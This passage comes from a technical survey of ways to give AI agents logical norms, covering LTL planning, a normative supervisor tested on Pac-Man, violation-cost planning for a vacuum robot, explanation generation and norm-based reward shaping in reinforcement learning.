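The algorithm also has trouble with norms about an agent's actions. In the kind of labelled MDP that Neufeld and colleagues use, propositions describe states, not actions. If a car must stop at a red light, the algorithm counts every state with a red light as bad, because "stop" is not a proposition and the prover cannot show that it is true. If the norm forbids drinking while driving, the algorithm counts no driving state as bad, although a driver could break the norm by drinking in any of them.

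A second algorithm therefore goes through the actions. It describes each one by what is true before and after it, and runs the theorem prover again with the action added as a fact. If the action turns a bad state into a compliant one, as stopping does at a red light, the algorithm removes the state from the bad list and makes the action mandatory there. If the action creates a violation in an otherwise compliant state, the algorithm prohibits it there. The resulting formulas use the "next" operator. For example, a formula prohibits an action in a certain state by prohibiting going from the action's "before" description to its "after" description in one step.

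This translation is inexact because two actions can have the same description. In a game that Neufeld and colleagues built, cutting down a tree takes the agent from "at a tree" to "at a piece of wood". Walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already contains wood has the same description, so a formula that prohibits the cutting also prohibits the walk.

### After the first violation

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a more serious problem. For the tailgated car, let a mean that the gaps to other vehicles are wide enough and s that the car slows down. The natural formula for its two duties is

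G(a) ∧ G(¬a → s)

If a is false even once, G(a) is false of the whole run, and so is the conjunction, whatever the car does afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another driver gets too close at one junction with probability 0.2, whatever the car does, and that the gaps are wide enough everywhere else. A policy that slows down when this happens and a policy that keeps its speed both satisfy the formula with probability 0.8, because the formula is already violated once the other driver gets too close. A planner that maximises this probability has no reason to prefer slowing down. If it breaks the tie using the task reward, and the reward is higher for arriving early, the car keeps its speed.

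Neufeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the formula requires full compliance, deleting the contrary-to-duty obligation doesn't change the formula's meaning, because an agent that always meets the main obligation never triggers the contrary-to-duty obligation.

The alternative is to demand only weak compliance, so that an agent may break the main obligation if it then fulfils the contrary-to-duty one. But then the main obligation makes no difference in most cases. For the car, weak compliance is just G(¬a → s), so the car need not keep its distance as long as it slows down whenever the gap is too small. Weak compliance suits the Privacy Act, where destroying the information is a legal defence. In a well-known example by James Forrester, one ought not to kill, but if one does kill, one ought to do it gently. Weak compliance is unsuitable there because it would permit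 any killing done gently.

A designer could rank the two formulas, maximising the probability of full compliance first and of weak compliance second. At the junction, both policies have a 0.8 chance of full compliance. The one that slows down always complies at least weakly, while the other does so only with probability 0.8, so the car slows down. Neufeld and colleagues suggest a similar combination as future work. However, if the car ever fails to slow down when it should, both formulas are false for the rest of the run, and it again has no reason to slow down next time, whereas a penalty for each separate violation would still give it one.

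Other logical encodings can avoid Chisholm's puzzle. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) does so by writing norms as constraints that other rules can pre-empt. In an LTL conjunction, by contrast, nothing can set G(a) aside once it has failed.

### A supervisor for a learning agent

Instead of translating norms into LTL, a designer can have the agent consult a deontic logic as it acts. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, built a "normative supervisor" that checks a trained agent's options at every step:

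1. The supervisor turns the current state into a list of facts and adds the norms as rules of defeasible deontic logic.
2. A theorem prover works out which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the actions that do not comply, and the agent takes whichever of the others its learned policy values most.
4. If no action complies, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. For each action, it adds the assumption that the action is obligatory, and counts the rules that then apply minus the rules that are defeated. The agent chooses among the actions with the highest score.

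*Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) distinguishes enforcement by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, from enforcement by sanctions, which respond to violations. The supervisor regiments the agent's behaviour as long as the agent has a compliant option, and logs each violation it can't prevent. A designer can change the norms without retraining the agent.

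The score for the lesser evil is crude because it counts every rule equally. A designer who happens to write one norm as two rules could double its influence.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the video game Pac-Man. The agent moves through a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that wander at random. It gets 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses a point for every move. The ghosts normally kill Pac-Man, but when it eats a "power pellet" they become scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. The main norm, which Noothigattu and colleagues had introduced, is a ban on eating ghosts.

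The norm is about eating, but the agent only chooses directions, so the supervisor needs extra rules to connect the two. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could be in the cell to the north when the agent arrives.

The agent trained for 250 games and then played 1,000 games under each set of norms:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
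| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 (all orange) |
| Eat no ghosts and keep off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and keep out of the areas around some power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts reduced the number eaten by about 97 percent and hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. The average score fell because the agent no longer collected points for ghosts. Noothigattu and colleagues' system ate 0.03 ghosts per game, so the supervisor's advantage is its explicit rules and log of violations, not better compliance.

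Nearly all the remaining violations in the log happened when Pac-Man was in a passage between two scared ghosts, where even standing still counted as eating one. Neufeld and colleagues prove that Pac-Man has no compliant action in only two situations, this one and when a scared ghost blocks the way out of a dead end. *A semantic framework for socially adaptive agents* describes agents that adopt LTL norms while running and, in situations like these, can abort to avoid breaking one. Aborting can be unsafe, though, for example when a car has to stop in traffic.

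A further test added a contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. Neufeld and colleagues took from the log a position where every available action broke the main ban. With the new rule, moving east or west broke two norms and standing still broke only one, so the supervisor recommended standing still. A single LTL formula could not guide this kind of choice. The test covered only one position, not a series of games.

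In another variant, Pac-Man could eat ghosts freely for the rest of a game once it had broken the ban. It broke the ban 55 times in 1,000 games, whereas under the plain ban it ate about 43 ghosts in total. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to collect the extra points and got into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. That is plausible, but a difference of this size could also be due to chance.

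### The merchant in the forest

The Merchant game allows a direct comparison of the supervisor with LTL formulas. A merchant crosses a forest to reach a market, and earns rewards for collecting wood and ore on the way and for delivering them. Bandits attack in certain areas. The merchant can fight them, hand over its goods or try to escape, but escape always fails in the version that Neufeld and colleagues tested. The merchant is not allowed to go straight back to the cell it just left.

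The comparison is not quite even. Neufeld and colleagues ran the supervisor with a trained agent, but the software they wanted to use to enforce the LTL formulas was still in development, so they manually selected the best path each formula allowed. The results therefore show what the formulas permit, not how well an agent would learn to follow them.

One set of norms required the merchant to protect the environment. Picking up wood counted as deforestation but was permitted if the merchant was not already carrying any. The LTL formula and the supervisor both led the merchant along the same path, where it picked up one piece of wood. Their paths also matched when cutting down trees counted as deforestation too and permission to pick up wood implied permission to cut it. In the Privacy Act, the same kind of dependence between permissions had caused trouble.

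The other set of norms required the merchant to be a pacifist. It had to avoid dangerous areas, and if it was in one, it had to negotiate, which meant giving the bandits its goods. The map made it impossible to reach the market without crossing at least one dangerous area. This time the approaches gave different results:

| Approach | What the merchant does |
|---|---|
| LTL, full compliance | It never leaves its home area, because the formula amounts to "never be in danger" |
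| LTL, weak compliance | It goes through both dangerous areas, since the formula only requires it to hand over its goods there |
| Supervisor | It crosses the area it cannot avoid, hands over its goods, and stays out of the other one |

The supervisor produced the result Neufeld and colleagues wanted on a single deterministic map, which they designed to test this kind of norm. The test therefore illustrates the contrary-to-duty problem but does not measure how common it is.

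### Trouble more than one step ahead

The supervisor checks only the next action. At a fork in the forest, for example, the left path might have more wood but lead after three steps to bandits, with no way around them, while the right path is safe. The first step to the left breaks no norm, so the supervisor allows it, and the merchant's learned policy prefers it because of the wood. By the time the supervisor detects that the next step would break a norm, the merchant has no compliant option left. A planner with the formula "never be in danger" would compare whole paths and go right.

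The designer can add norms to keep the agent away from such traps. Neufeld and colleagues tried forbidding Pac-Man to touch the power pellets, because it can eat ghosts only after a pellet has scared them. The agent complied perfectly but won only 13.9% of its games, even though it could have won without eating any power pellets. One reason was that the forbidden cells created new dead ends where the ghosts could catch it. Another was that its policy did not take the new norm into account. When the supervisor blocked the policy's top-ranked move, the next best action was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man stayed there until the situation changed or a ghost ate it.

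An agent that took its norms into account during training could learn to plan with them in mind. Neufeld trained agents with a second objective that penalised violations, and concluded from tests on simple computer games that this works best when combined with the supervisor.

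## Planning when not all norms can be obeyed

The normative supervisor picks the lesser evil one step at a time. An LTL planner plans further ahead, but it cannot rank violations once its norms are impossible to obey together. It joins the norms with "and" and looks for the policy most likely to make the resulting formula true. Suppose a vacuum robot has the norm that every room must always be clean, in a house where somebody keeps making messes. Every policy then has probability zero of satisfying the formula, so the planner counts both cleaning all day and never leaving the dock as optimal.

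Kasenberg and Scheutz start from the problem that a robot cannot always obey all its norms. They let the robot ignore a norm for a while, with a penalty that depends on how important the norm is and how long the robot ignores it.

### Suspending a norm

Each norm is a pair (w, φ), where φ is an LTL formula and w is a positive weight. At every time step, the robot chooses a physical action and decides whether to *keep* or *suspend* each norm. If it keeps a norm, the norm's automaton reads the labels of the next state as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton skips that state and stays where it is, and the robot incurs a penalty of w.

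For example, if the robot suspends G¬u as it enters the grid's forbidden cell, the automaton stays in *clean*, so the prohibition still applies at the next step.

The *violation cost* of a run is

W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …

where Wₜ is the total weight of the norms that the robot suspends at step t, and γ is the discount factor. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, describes the same cost without automata. For each norm, find the smallest set of time steps, after discounting, whose deletion leaves a run that satisfies the formula. The cost is the discounted size of that set times the norm's weight.

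This approach handles the tailgated car from the previous section. The car has one norm to keep its distance and another to slow down when the gap is too small. When another driver gets too close, the car is penalized for violating the first norm whatever it does, but it is penalized for violating the second only if it keeps its speed. If it fails to slow down once, it still has a reason to slow down the next time.

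Deleting time steps has stranger effects on other norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz do not discuss. Suppose a resident tells the robot once to stay out of the bedroom from then on, and the designer writes G(told → G¬bedroom). The robot can suspend the norm at every step it spends in the bedroom and incur a penalty each time, or it can suspend the norm only at the step in which the resident spoke, incur one penalty, and use the bedroom freely. The designer can prevent this by keeping *told* true for as long as the request stands and writing G(told → ¬bedroom).

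The method also fails for some goals. Suppose Ada's duties become Fc and Fm, "be at the circus sooner or later" and "be at the meeting sooner or later", and she can reach only one of them. If she never reaches the meeting, Fm stays false however many steps the planner deletes. Deleting steps therefore cannot make any run acceptable, and the planner again cannot rank policies. Writing the duty as G(friday → m) avoids the problem, because the planner can delete Friday afternoon and incur a penalty equal to that norm's weight.

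### From suspensions to a policy

The planner does most of its work before the robot moves:

1. It builds a product MDP whose states combine a state of the house with one automaton state for each norm. Each action combines a physical action with a keep-or-suspend choice for every norm. An artificial state before the real starting state lets the robot suspend norms from the outset.
2. It looks for *accepting end components*. An end component is a set of product states, with some of the actions available in them, in which the robot can stay forever and always get from any state to any other. It is accepting if a robot that keeps visiting all of it satisfies the automata's acceptance conditions.
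3. Inside each of these components it runs value iteration with the weights as costs. This gives the lowest expected violation cost of staying there forever.
4. A second round of value iteration extends these costs to all other states. It starts them at the worst possible value, the cost of suspending every norm forever, which is the sum of the weights divided by 1 − γ. States that cannot lead to an accepting component keep that value, so the robot avoids them.

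In step 3, the behaviour that violates the norms least within a component may leave out a state that the robot has to keep visiting, such as the dock if a norm requires it to return there repeatedly. Kasenberg and Scheutz make the robot choose a random allowed action with a small probability, so that it eventually visits every state in the component. In practice, they had more success by keeping only the least-violating actions and searching for end components again, which removed the problem in every domain they tried.

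The last part of the algorithm runs while the robot acts. The robot must choose which norms to suspend before it knows the outcome of its action. If it keeps the cleaning norm and the human then drops something, the automaton reads a dirty room and gets stuck in *broken*. So after each transition the robot revises its past suspensions. For each product state consistent with its history, it finds the lowest-cost series of keep-or-suspend choices that would have led there and adds the expected future cost. It continues from the state with the lowest total.

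The plan does not allow for these revisions, and as Kasenberg and Scheutz define the product MDP, this makes it too cautious about small risks. Suppose a move has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, an injury has weight 40,000, and γ is 0.99. The move's expected violation cost is 40. But in the plan the robot must either suspend the norm in advance, for a violation cost of 40,000, or keep it and risk a dead-end state with a violation cost of about 4 million, which averages about 4,000. It would therefore choose an alternative with a violation cost of 200. However, the violation costs that Kasenberg and Scheutz report for their own scenarios count injuries only when they happen.

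### The vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm in a simulated house with two rooms. The robot starts in one and a human in the other. At each time step the human changes rooms with probability 0.125 and, in most scenarios, makes a harmless mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming drains the robot's battery, which it can recharge only at the dock, and some messes damage it permanently. The discount factor is 0.99, and there are four norms:

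| Norm | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | duty | 1 |
| Do not get damaged | safety | 200 |
| Do not injure humans or let them come to harm | moral | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | social | 5 |

In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It can't keep both rooms clean all the time, and if it never recharges, it will eventually stop cleaning for good. The planner penalizes suspending the norm now and then less than suspending it forever, so the robot vacuums for as long as it can, recharges and starts again.

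The second scenario adds the safety norm and a puddle that would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps. Waiting leaves the room dirty for three steps, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 ≈ 2.97. Vacuuming up the puddle carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. If the human makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes and cleans that.

In the third scenario, broken glass on the floor injures the human each time they enter and damages the robot if it vacuums. The robot cannot warn anyone. Ignoring the glass for even one step incurs a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, against 200 for vacuuming it up, so the robot vacuums despite the damage. Norman, Gasparini and Kollingbaum (2018) describe this pattern, in which an agent breaks one norm now to avoid a more serious violation later. A supervisor that checks only the next action could miss this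 pattern.

In the fourth scenario the robot can warn the human about the glass, but the human may be on the phone. Reaching them takes one step, and with probability 0.8 they are still talking when the robot arrives. If the robot warns them and then leaves the glass where it is forever, the expected cost is

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96

Vacuuming up the glass costs 200 and doing nothing costs far more, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

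The robot could also wait beside the human until the call ends, since in this scenario nobody changes rooms while on the phone. Kasenberg and Scheutz don't give a penalty for waiting. The likely drawback is that the human might hang up and walk into the glass before the robot speaks. With these weights, a 1 in 8,000 chance of an injury is as bad as an interruption.

The researchers judged success only by their own intuition, and Kasenberg reports that the results in each simulated domain "matched our intuition about the right behavior". They chose the weights themselves, did not ask anyone else to judge the behaviour, and did not compare it with another planner's. Some people would surely want a cleaning robot to remove broken glass, if only because the next visitor will not have heard the warning.

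### How much the future counts

Whether the robot leaves the glass on the floor depends on the discount factor. The cost of warning the human and then ignoring the glass is 4γ + 1/(1 − γ), and nearly all of it comes from the second term, the cost of a room that stays dirty forever. Only the 0.99 row below comes from the paper. The other rows are new arithmetic with the same formula:

| Discount factor | Warn, then ignore the glass | Vacuum it up | Cheaper option |
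|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.6 | 200 | ignore it |
| 0.99 | 103.96 | 200 | ignore it |
| 0.996 | 254 | 200 | vacuum it up |
| 0.999 | 1,004 | 200 | vacuum it up |

The outcome changes at a value of γ just below 0.995. If the robot breaks a norm of weight 1 forever, the total penalty is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 250 when γ is 0.996, and the weight for damaging the robot lies between the two. A designer who picked 0.99 over 0.996 would probably not realise that this choice determines what happens to the glass.

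Discounting also gives distant injuries little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury that is certain to happen 530 steps from now carries a slightly smaller penalty than damaging the robot now. If a step lasts a minute, that injury is less than nine hours away, and it is hard to see why it should matter two hundred times less than an immediate one.

Kasenberg and Scheutz call the discounting of future wrongs debatable, but they use it because a norm that the robot has to keep breaking would otherwise have an infinite cost. They consider two alternatives. A planner with a fixed time horizon would also be short-sighted, since it ignores everything beyond the horizon. A planner that minimises the average cost per step would ignore temporary violations. It would vacuum up the glass, because the damage happens once while the room would otherwise stay dirty forever, but for the same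 reason it would count a single injury as costing nothing. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest a hybrid as future work.

Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, object to discounting for a different reason. They want to guarantee quantities such as the expected time to finish a task, which a discounted total does not represent. They instead add up costs without discounting and stop counting once no further progress on the task is possible. This works for a task that ends, but not for a norm that applies indefinitely, such as a ban on injuring people.

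### Is this a reward function in disguise?

After building the product MDP, the planner minimises an expected discounted sum of numbers. Negating each number gives an ordinary Markov reward on the product states. For a related planner, Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, turn preferences between formulas into rewards in a product MDP and prove that maximising those rewards best satisfies the preferences.

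The criticism that this is a reward method expressed in logic is therefore mostly fair as a description of the calculation. The weights set exchange rates between norms, just as penalties do, so the moral norm does not have strict priority over the others. One injury is as bad as damaging the robot 200 times, and a 1 in 200 risk of an injury is as bad as certain damage to the robot.

The formulas still make a practical difference. The designer supplies one number per norm, and the automata determine which histories are penalized and what the robot has to remember. The robot's other rewards are also kept separate from the penalties. In the simulated shop, the trinket's value to the agent offset part of the penalty for theft. Here the planner finds the actions that best satisfy the norms, and any other reward can only affect the choice among them. This separation depends on what the designer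 counts as a norm. The vacuum robot's cleaning job is counted as one, so it does compete with the others.

### Minimum-violation planning

The idea of skipping time steps for a penalty comes from robotics. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) consider a self-driving car that should stay in the right lane when that lane is blocked. To measure how badly a trip breaks a rule, they erase parts of the trip until the rest obeys the rule, then multiply the duration of the erased parts by the rule's priority. They add up these amounts within each class of rules and compare the classes lexicographically. They did not need a discount factor because a trip ends. They tested the planner in simulation and on an autonomous vehicle. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge the similarity and extend the idea to settings that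 involve chance and to behaviour that never ends.

Reyes Castro and colleagues rank reaching the destination above all the rules. Their planner minimises violations only among trips that arrive, so, taken literally, it would break any safety rule rather than fail to arrive. For social norms, this order should often be reversed. The shop robot, for example, should go home without the trinket if it can get it only by stealing.

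*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) instead gives the robot a reward for each formula it satisfies completely and maximises the total. The algorithm finds the best combination in a single search, without trying every subset of formulas. But the robot gets no credit for nearly satisfying a formula. A car that briefly leaves its lane to pass a parked vehicle loses the whole reward for the lane rule, and then has no reason under that rule to move back. The vacuum robot would lose the cleaning reward at the first mess. The algorithm also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain.

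The cost of a violation can also depend on which fact breaks the rule. In *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015), the user assigns a cost to each proposition, and the planner calculates the cost of a violation from these costs.

More recent work on vehicles makes strict priorities easier to compute. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a temporal logic for continuous signals, such as a car's position, and ranks all the rules in a single order. The planner rounds the violations and combines them into one number, with the most important rule first, which an ordinary solver can minimise. For example, in decimal, a violation of 2 on the higher rule and 7 on the lower one becomes 27, which is better than 30. Strict priority depends on the rounding here, because it rules out arbitrarily small violations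 of the higher rule. The solver is deterministic, so this approach does not cover the unpredictable human in the vacuum robot example either.

### Partial success and ordered preferences

Lacerda and colleagues do account for chance when planning, but they specify the task with a single formula that a finite run can satisfy. In their example, a robot has to check every office in a building where some doors may be closed. The planner first maximises the probability of finishing the whole task, then maximises the expected progress if it cannot finish, and finally minimises the cost. It measures progress by how close the formula's automaton is to an accepting state. It treats a move between automaton states as shorter if more combinations of propositions trigger it, on the assumption that such moves are easier.

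Measuring how close the robot gets to an accepting state handles goals that it will never fully reach, which deleting time steps cannot do. But the measure does not account for importance, so the robot gets no extra credit for checking the office with the gas leak before the one with the stationery. Kasenberg and Scheutz also consider the measure better suited to finding routes than to balancing norms.

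Li and colleagues let the user state the fallbacks. Their language has one operator for "A, or failing that B" and another for "this preference matters more than that one". Suppose a robot should clean both rooms, or failing that the kitchen. Less importantly, it should be back on its dock by noon, or failing that by evening. Their definitions give each outcome a dissatisfaction score:

| Rooms cleaned | Back on the dock | Score |
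|---|---|---|
| both | by noon | 0.2 |
| both | by evening | 0.4 |
| kitchen only | by noon | 0.6 |
| kitchen only | by evening | 0.8 |
| anything else | | 1 |

"Failing that" is close to a contrary-to-duty obligation, since a designer can write "no fence, or failing that a white one". The scores also preserve strict priority when outcomes are certain. When outcomes are uncertain, priority can be violated, because the planner minimises the *expected* score and the equal steps between scores act as weights that nobody chose. For example, a policy that always cleans both rooms and docks by evening scores 0.4. Another policy docks by noon but has only a 60 percent chance of cleaning both rooms, and otherwise cleans just the kitchen. It scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the planner chooses it, although it fails on the more important preference 40 percent of the time.

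These planners need a complete ranking. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2022) studies MDPs in which the user may leave some outcomes incomparable, as Ada might with the circus and the meeting. A single reward function cannot represent this incomparability.

Agents that learn by trial and error can also use strict priority. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) ranks a temporal specification above an ordinary reward, and measures the reward by its long-run average instead of discounting it. The proof covers specifications that no finite stretch of bad behaviour can make false, such as "keep returning to the dock", in environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other. Under these conditions, either some policy satisfies the specification with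 probability 1, or every policy satisfies it with probability 0. In the second case the best policy only maximizes the reward, so an agent with an impossible norm would behave as if it had no norm, whereas a penalty for violations would still make it comply as far as it can.

Some systems change the list of norms instead of assigning penalties to violations. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) assumes that an agent must permanently drop or modify a conflicting norm, and looks for the most important and relevant conflict-free set. The vacuum robot, by contrast, suspends the phone norm only when it gives its warning, and the norm applies again to the next call. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), norms arrive and change over time, and an agent must check a plan against its beliefs about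 what is permissible before carrying it out. These norms limit the agent's actions but don't motivate them, which would suit the phone norm but would not make a robot start cleaning.

### Explaining a violation

Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, changed the 2018 planner in ways that make its choices easier to explain. Each norm now has a lexicographic priority as well as a weight, and weights count only between norms of equal priority. The planner no longer discounts, and it evaluates only whether the robot has satisfied or violated each formula by the end of a run, not how long a violation lasted.

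Dropping the time steps removes the problem of distant injuries but brings back the older problem that, once the robot has said a word to somebody on the phone, talking through the rest of the call adds no further penalty under that norm. Kasenberg and colleagues partly avoid this with an extension of LTL that can count violations of a norm separately for each object, so stealing two items is worse than stealing one.

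The example is again a robot in a shop. It has a norm to leave with as many things as possible and a more important norm against shoplifting. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot can afford either but not both. It buys the glasses and leaves.

Users can ask whether something happened or why it did, and the system translates the question into an LTL formula ψ. For a "why" question it takes up to three steps:

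1. It checks whether ψ is true of what the robot did. If a user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether the robot could have made ψ false. The robot could not have bought both items, and it says so.
3. Otherwise, it gives the opposite of ψ the highest priority and plans again. This produces the best course of action in which ψ is false, and the system compares the norms broken there with the norms the robot actually broke.

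If the user asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, the third step finds a plan in which the robot takes both items, pays for the watch and walks out. The robot answers that it could have done this, but "that would have violated more important rules". If asked further, it can describe the plan and name the rule. The system also computes and stores the smallest set of facts that proves the violation, namely that at the third time step the robot would have left the shop, holding the glasses, without having bought them. Its replies do not yet use these facts, but could if a user wanted more evidence.

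An agent with a reward function could also plan again under a constraint and compare the total rewards. A vector of rewards could show which norm the agent gave up. With the formulas, the answer can also include the condition under which the norm applies and the moment the agent broke it. The formulas also let users ask about patterns over time, not just single actions. The explanation comes from the same norms and priorities that produced the behaviour, so the robot does not invent it afterwards.

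The robot's answer relies on the ranking, so it can say that the ban on theft is more important, but not why. With weights, even that answer would be harder to give honestly. If the human in the phone scenario asked the 2018 robot why it left the glass on the floor, "not getting damaged is more important" would be incomplete. The full reason is that the penalties for leaving the room dirty forever add up to 100, which is less than the penalty of 200 for getting damaged, and that the robot would have cleaned up the glass if the discount factor had been 0.996.

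There is little evidence yet on whether such explanations help people. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues turned the output into ordinary English. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk found the resulting dialogues easier to understand than those of two baseline systems, but they trusted the system more than only one of the baselines. Both baselines used the same explanation algorithm as the system and differed mainly in how they worded the answers, so the 2020 paper warns against treating the study as support for the algorithm itself.

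The explanation method also requires a deterministic environment, because it compares the robot's behaviour with a single alternative course of events. In the vacuum robot's house, each alternative would have a range of outcomes. Kasenberg and colleagues say it is unclear how a robot should explain itself when it chose well but broke a norm through bad luck.

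## Combining logical norms with learned rewards

The planners in the previous section need to know the probability of each outcome of each action in advance. Many agents lack this information and learn by trial and error. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the return it can expect from taking each action in each state and choosing the best actions afterwards, and it corrects these estimates as it gains experience. A designer can give such an agent norms written in logic by turning the formulas into bonuses or penalties and adding them to the reward it already learns from.

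### Paying an agent to obey

In 2019 Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, named after a *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan describe it as a list of pairs (φ, r), where φ is an LTLf formula and r is a reward. LTLf is suitable because training consists of finite episodes. An automaton for each formula runs alongside the environment, and the agent receives r at every step where its history so far satisfies φ. As with a reward machine, ordinary learning algorithms work once each automaton's state is part of the agent's state.

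Conditional norms bring back the problem of vacuous truth, because the agent also collects the reward r at steps where the norm does not apply. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles, prolonging episodes to collect more of it.

They illustrate the problem with a small version of the Merchant game. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it sells at the market. The norm forbids cutting trees. The merchant starts among bandits, and it can fight its way out or keep trying to escape, which never works and ends the episode after 15 attempts with a loss of 50. Its three main options have these returns:

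| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Mine the ore, spare the tree, go to market | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Mine the ore, cut the tree, go to market | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stay with the bandits | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

With γ = 0.9, sparing the tree is better than cutting it only if the payment r is above 103.1, and better than staying with the bandits only if r is below 60, so no payment meets both conditions.

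However, this calculation overstates the value of cutting the tree, because it deducts only one step's payment. Once a history violates G(tree → ¬cut), no continuation can satisfy the formula, so under the bolt's definition the merchant loses every later payment too. With that correction, sparing the tree is better than cutting it if r is above about 22, and any payment between 22 and 60 produces the right behaviour. The original figures are correct if the automaton restarts after each violation, which a designer would usually want, since otherwise the merchant has no reason to spare the next tree.

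### Penalising violations

Neufeld and colleagues therefore replaced the payments with penalties. In their *normative restraining bolt*, each formula describes a violation, and the agent incurs a penalty when the formula becomes true. This resembles Alan Ross Anderson's 1958 proposal that failing to do what is obligatory necessarily leads to a sanction.

In the table, q is the condition that triggers the norm, p is what the norm requires, d is a deadline and e is an exception.

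| Norm | Violation formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: p whenever q | F(q ∧ ¬p) | Keep quiet when someone is on the phone |
| Maintenance: after q, keep p true until d | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) | Once the baby is asleep, keep the lights off until morning |
| Achievement: after q, make p true before d | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) | After borrowing a key, return it before closing time |
| Exception to the immediate norm when e holds | F(q ∧ ¬p ∧ e), with a payment that cancels the penalty | Speak during the call if the caller has invited it |

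While nobody is on the phone, the first norm does not affect the agent's return, so the agent has no reason to prolong the episode.

A formula that begins with F stays true after the first violation, so the agent would keep incurring the penalty whatever it did next. To prevent this, the automaton returns to its initial state after the agent violates an immediate or achievement norm. After the agent violates a maintenance norm, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so the norm still applies until the deadline. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner similarly keeps an automaton in its current state when it suspends a norm.

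Under an achievement norm, a robot that misses the deadline for returning a key incurs one penalty, and then the automaton resets. Because of this reset, the robot has no further reason to return the key unless the designer adds another norm about late returns.

Each exception adds a reward that cancels the penalty for breaking a norm, which can go wrong when exceptions overlap. Suppose the ban on fences at holiday cottages has a penalty of 100, and the seaside permission has a reward of 100 that cancels it. If a second permission allows fences for dog owners, it needs its own reward of 100. A dog owner by the sea then receives 200 and loses 100, for a net reward of 100 for putting up a fence. In defeasible deontic logic, the two permissions would lift the ban without creating an incentive to put up a fence. The designer can avoid the problem by merging overlapping exceptions into one formula,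 but must first notice that they overlap.

Neufeld and colleagues also let the automata read the agent's actions as well as the facts about each state. This removes an earlier difficulty with LTL translations, in which two actions could have the same description.

They tested the bolt in the Merchant game, training the agent for 5,000 episodes on each set of norms. In one test, extracting wood carried a penalty of 100 but was permitted for a merchant that had no wood yet, and the merchant extracted wood exactly once. In another, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset or incur a penalty of 50, and it took a shorter and less profitable route. These results show that the encodings can work on a map the group designed, but not how reliably such agents learn in general.

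### A second duty after the first has failed

The main advantage of separate penalties is that they can handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose breaking the first duty has a penalty of r₁ and breaking the second has a penalty of r₂. An agent that breaks only the first loses r₁, and an agent that breaks both loses r₁ + r₂. An agent that has broken the first duty, for whatever reason, can therefore still avoid losing r₂ by keeping the second. This gives the tailgated car a reason to slow down, as it had with Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner.

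Chisholm's story about Jones can be handled the same way. Let r₁ be the penalty for not going to help, r₂ for going without telling the neighbours, and r₃ for telling them he is coming and then staying at home:

| What Jones does | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| Goes and tells them | 0 |
| Goes without telling them | r₂ |
| Stays at home and tells them nothing | r₁ |
| Stays at home after telling them he is coming | r₁ + r₃ |

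Jones's best option is both to go and to tell his neighbours. If he can't or won't go, his best remaining option is to tell them nothing. The table avoids contradiction because it only ranks courses of action. It doesn't contain the statement that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, so an agent using it could not draw further conclusions from that statement.

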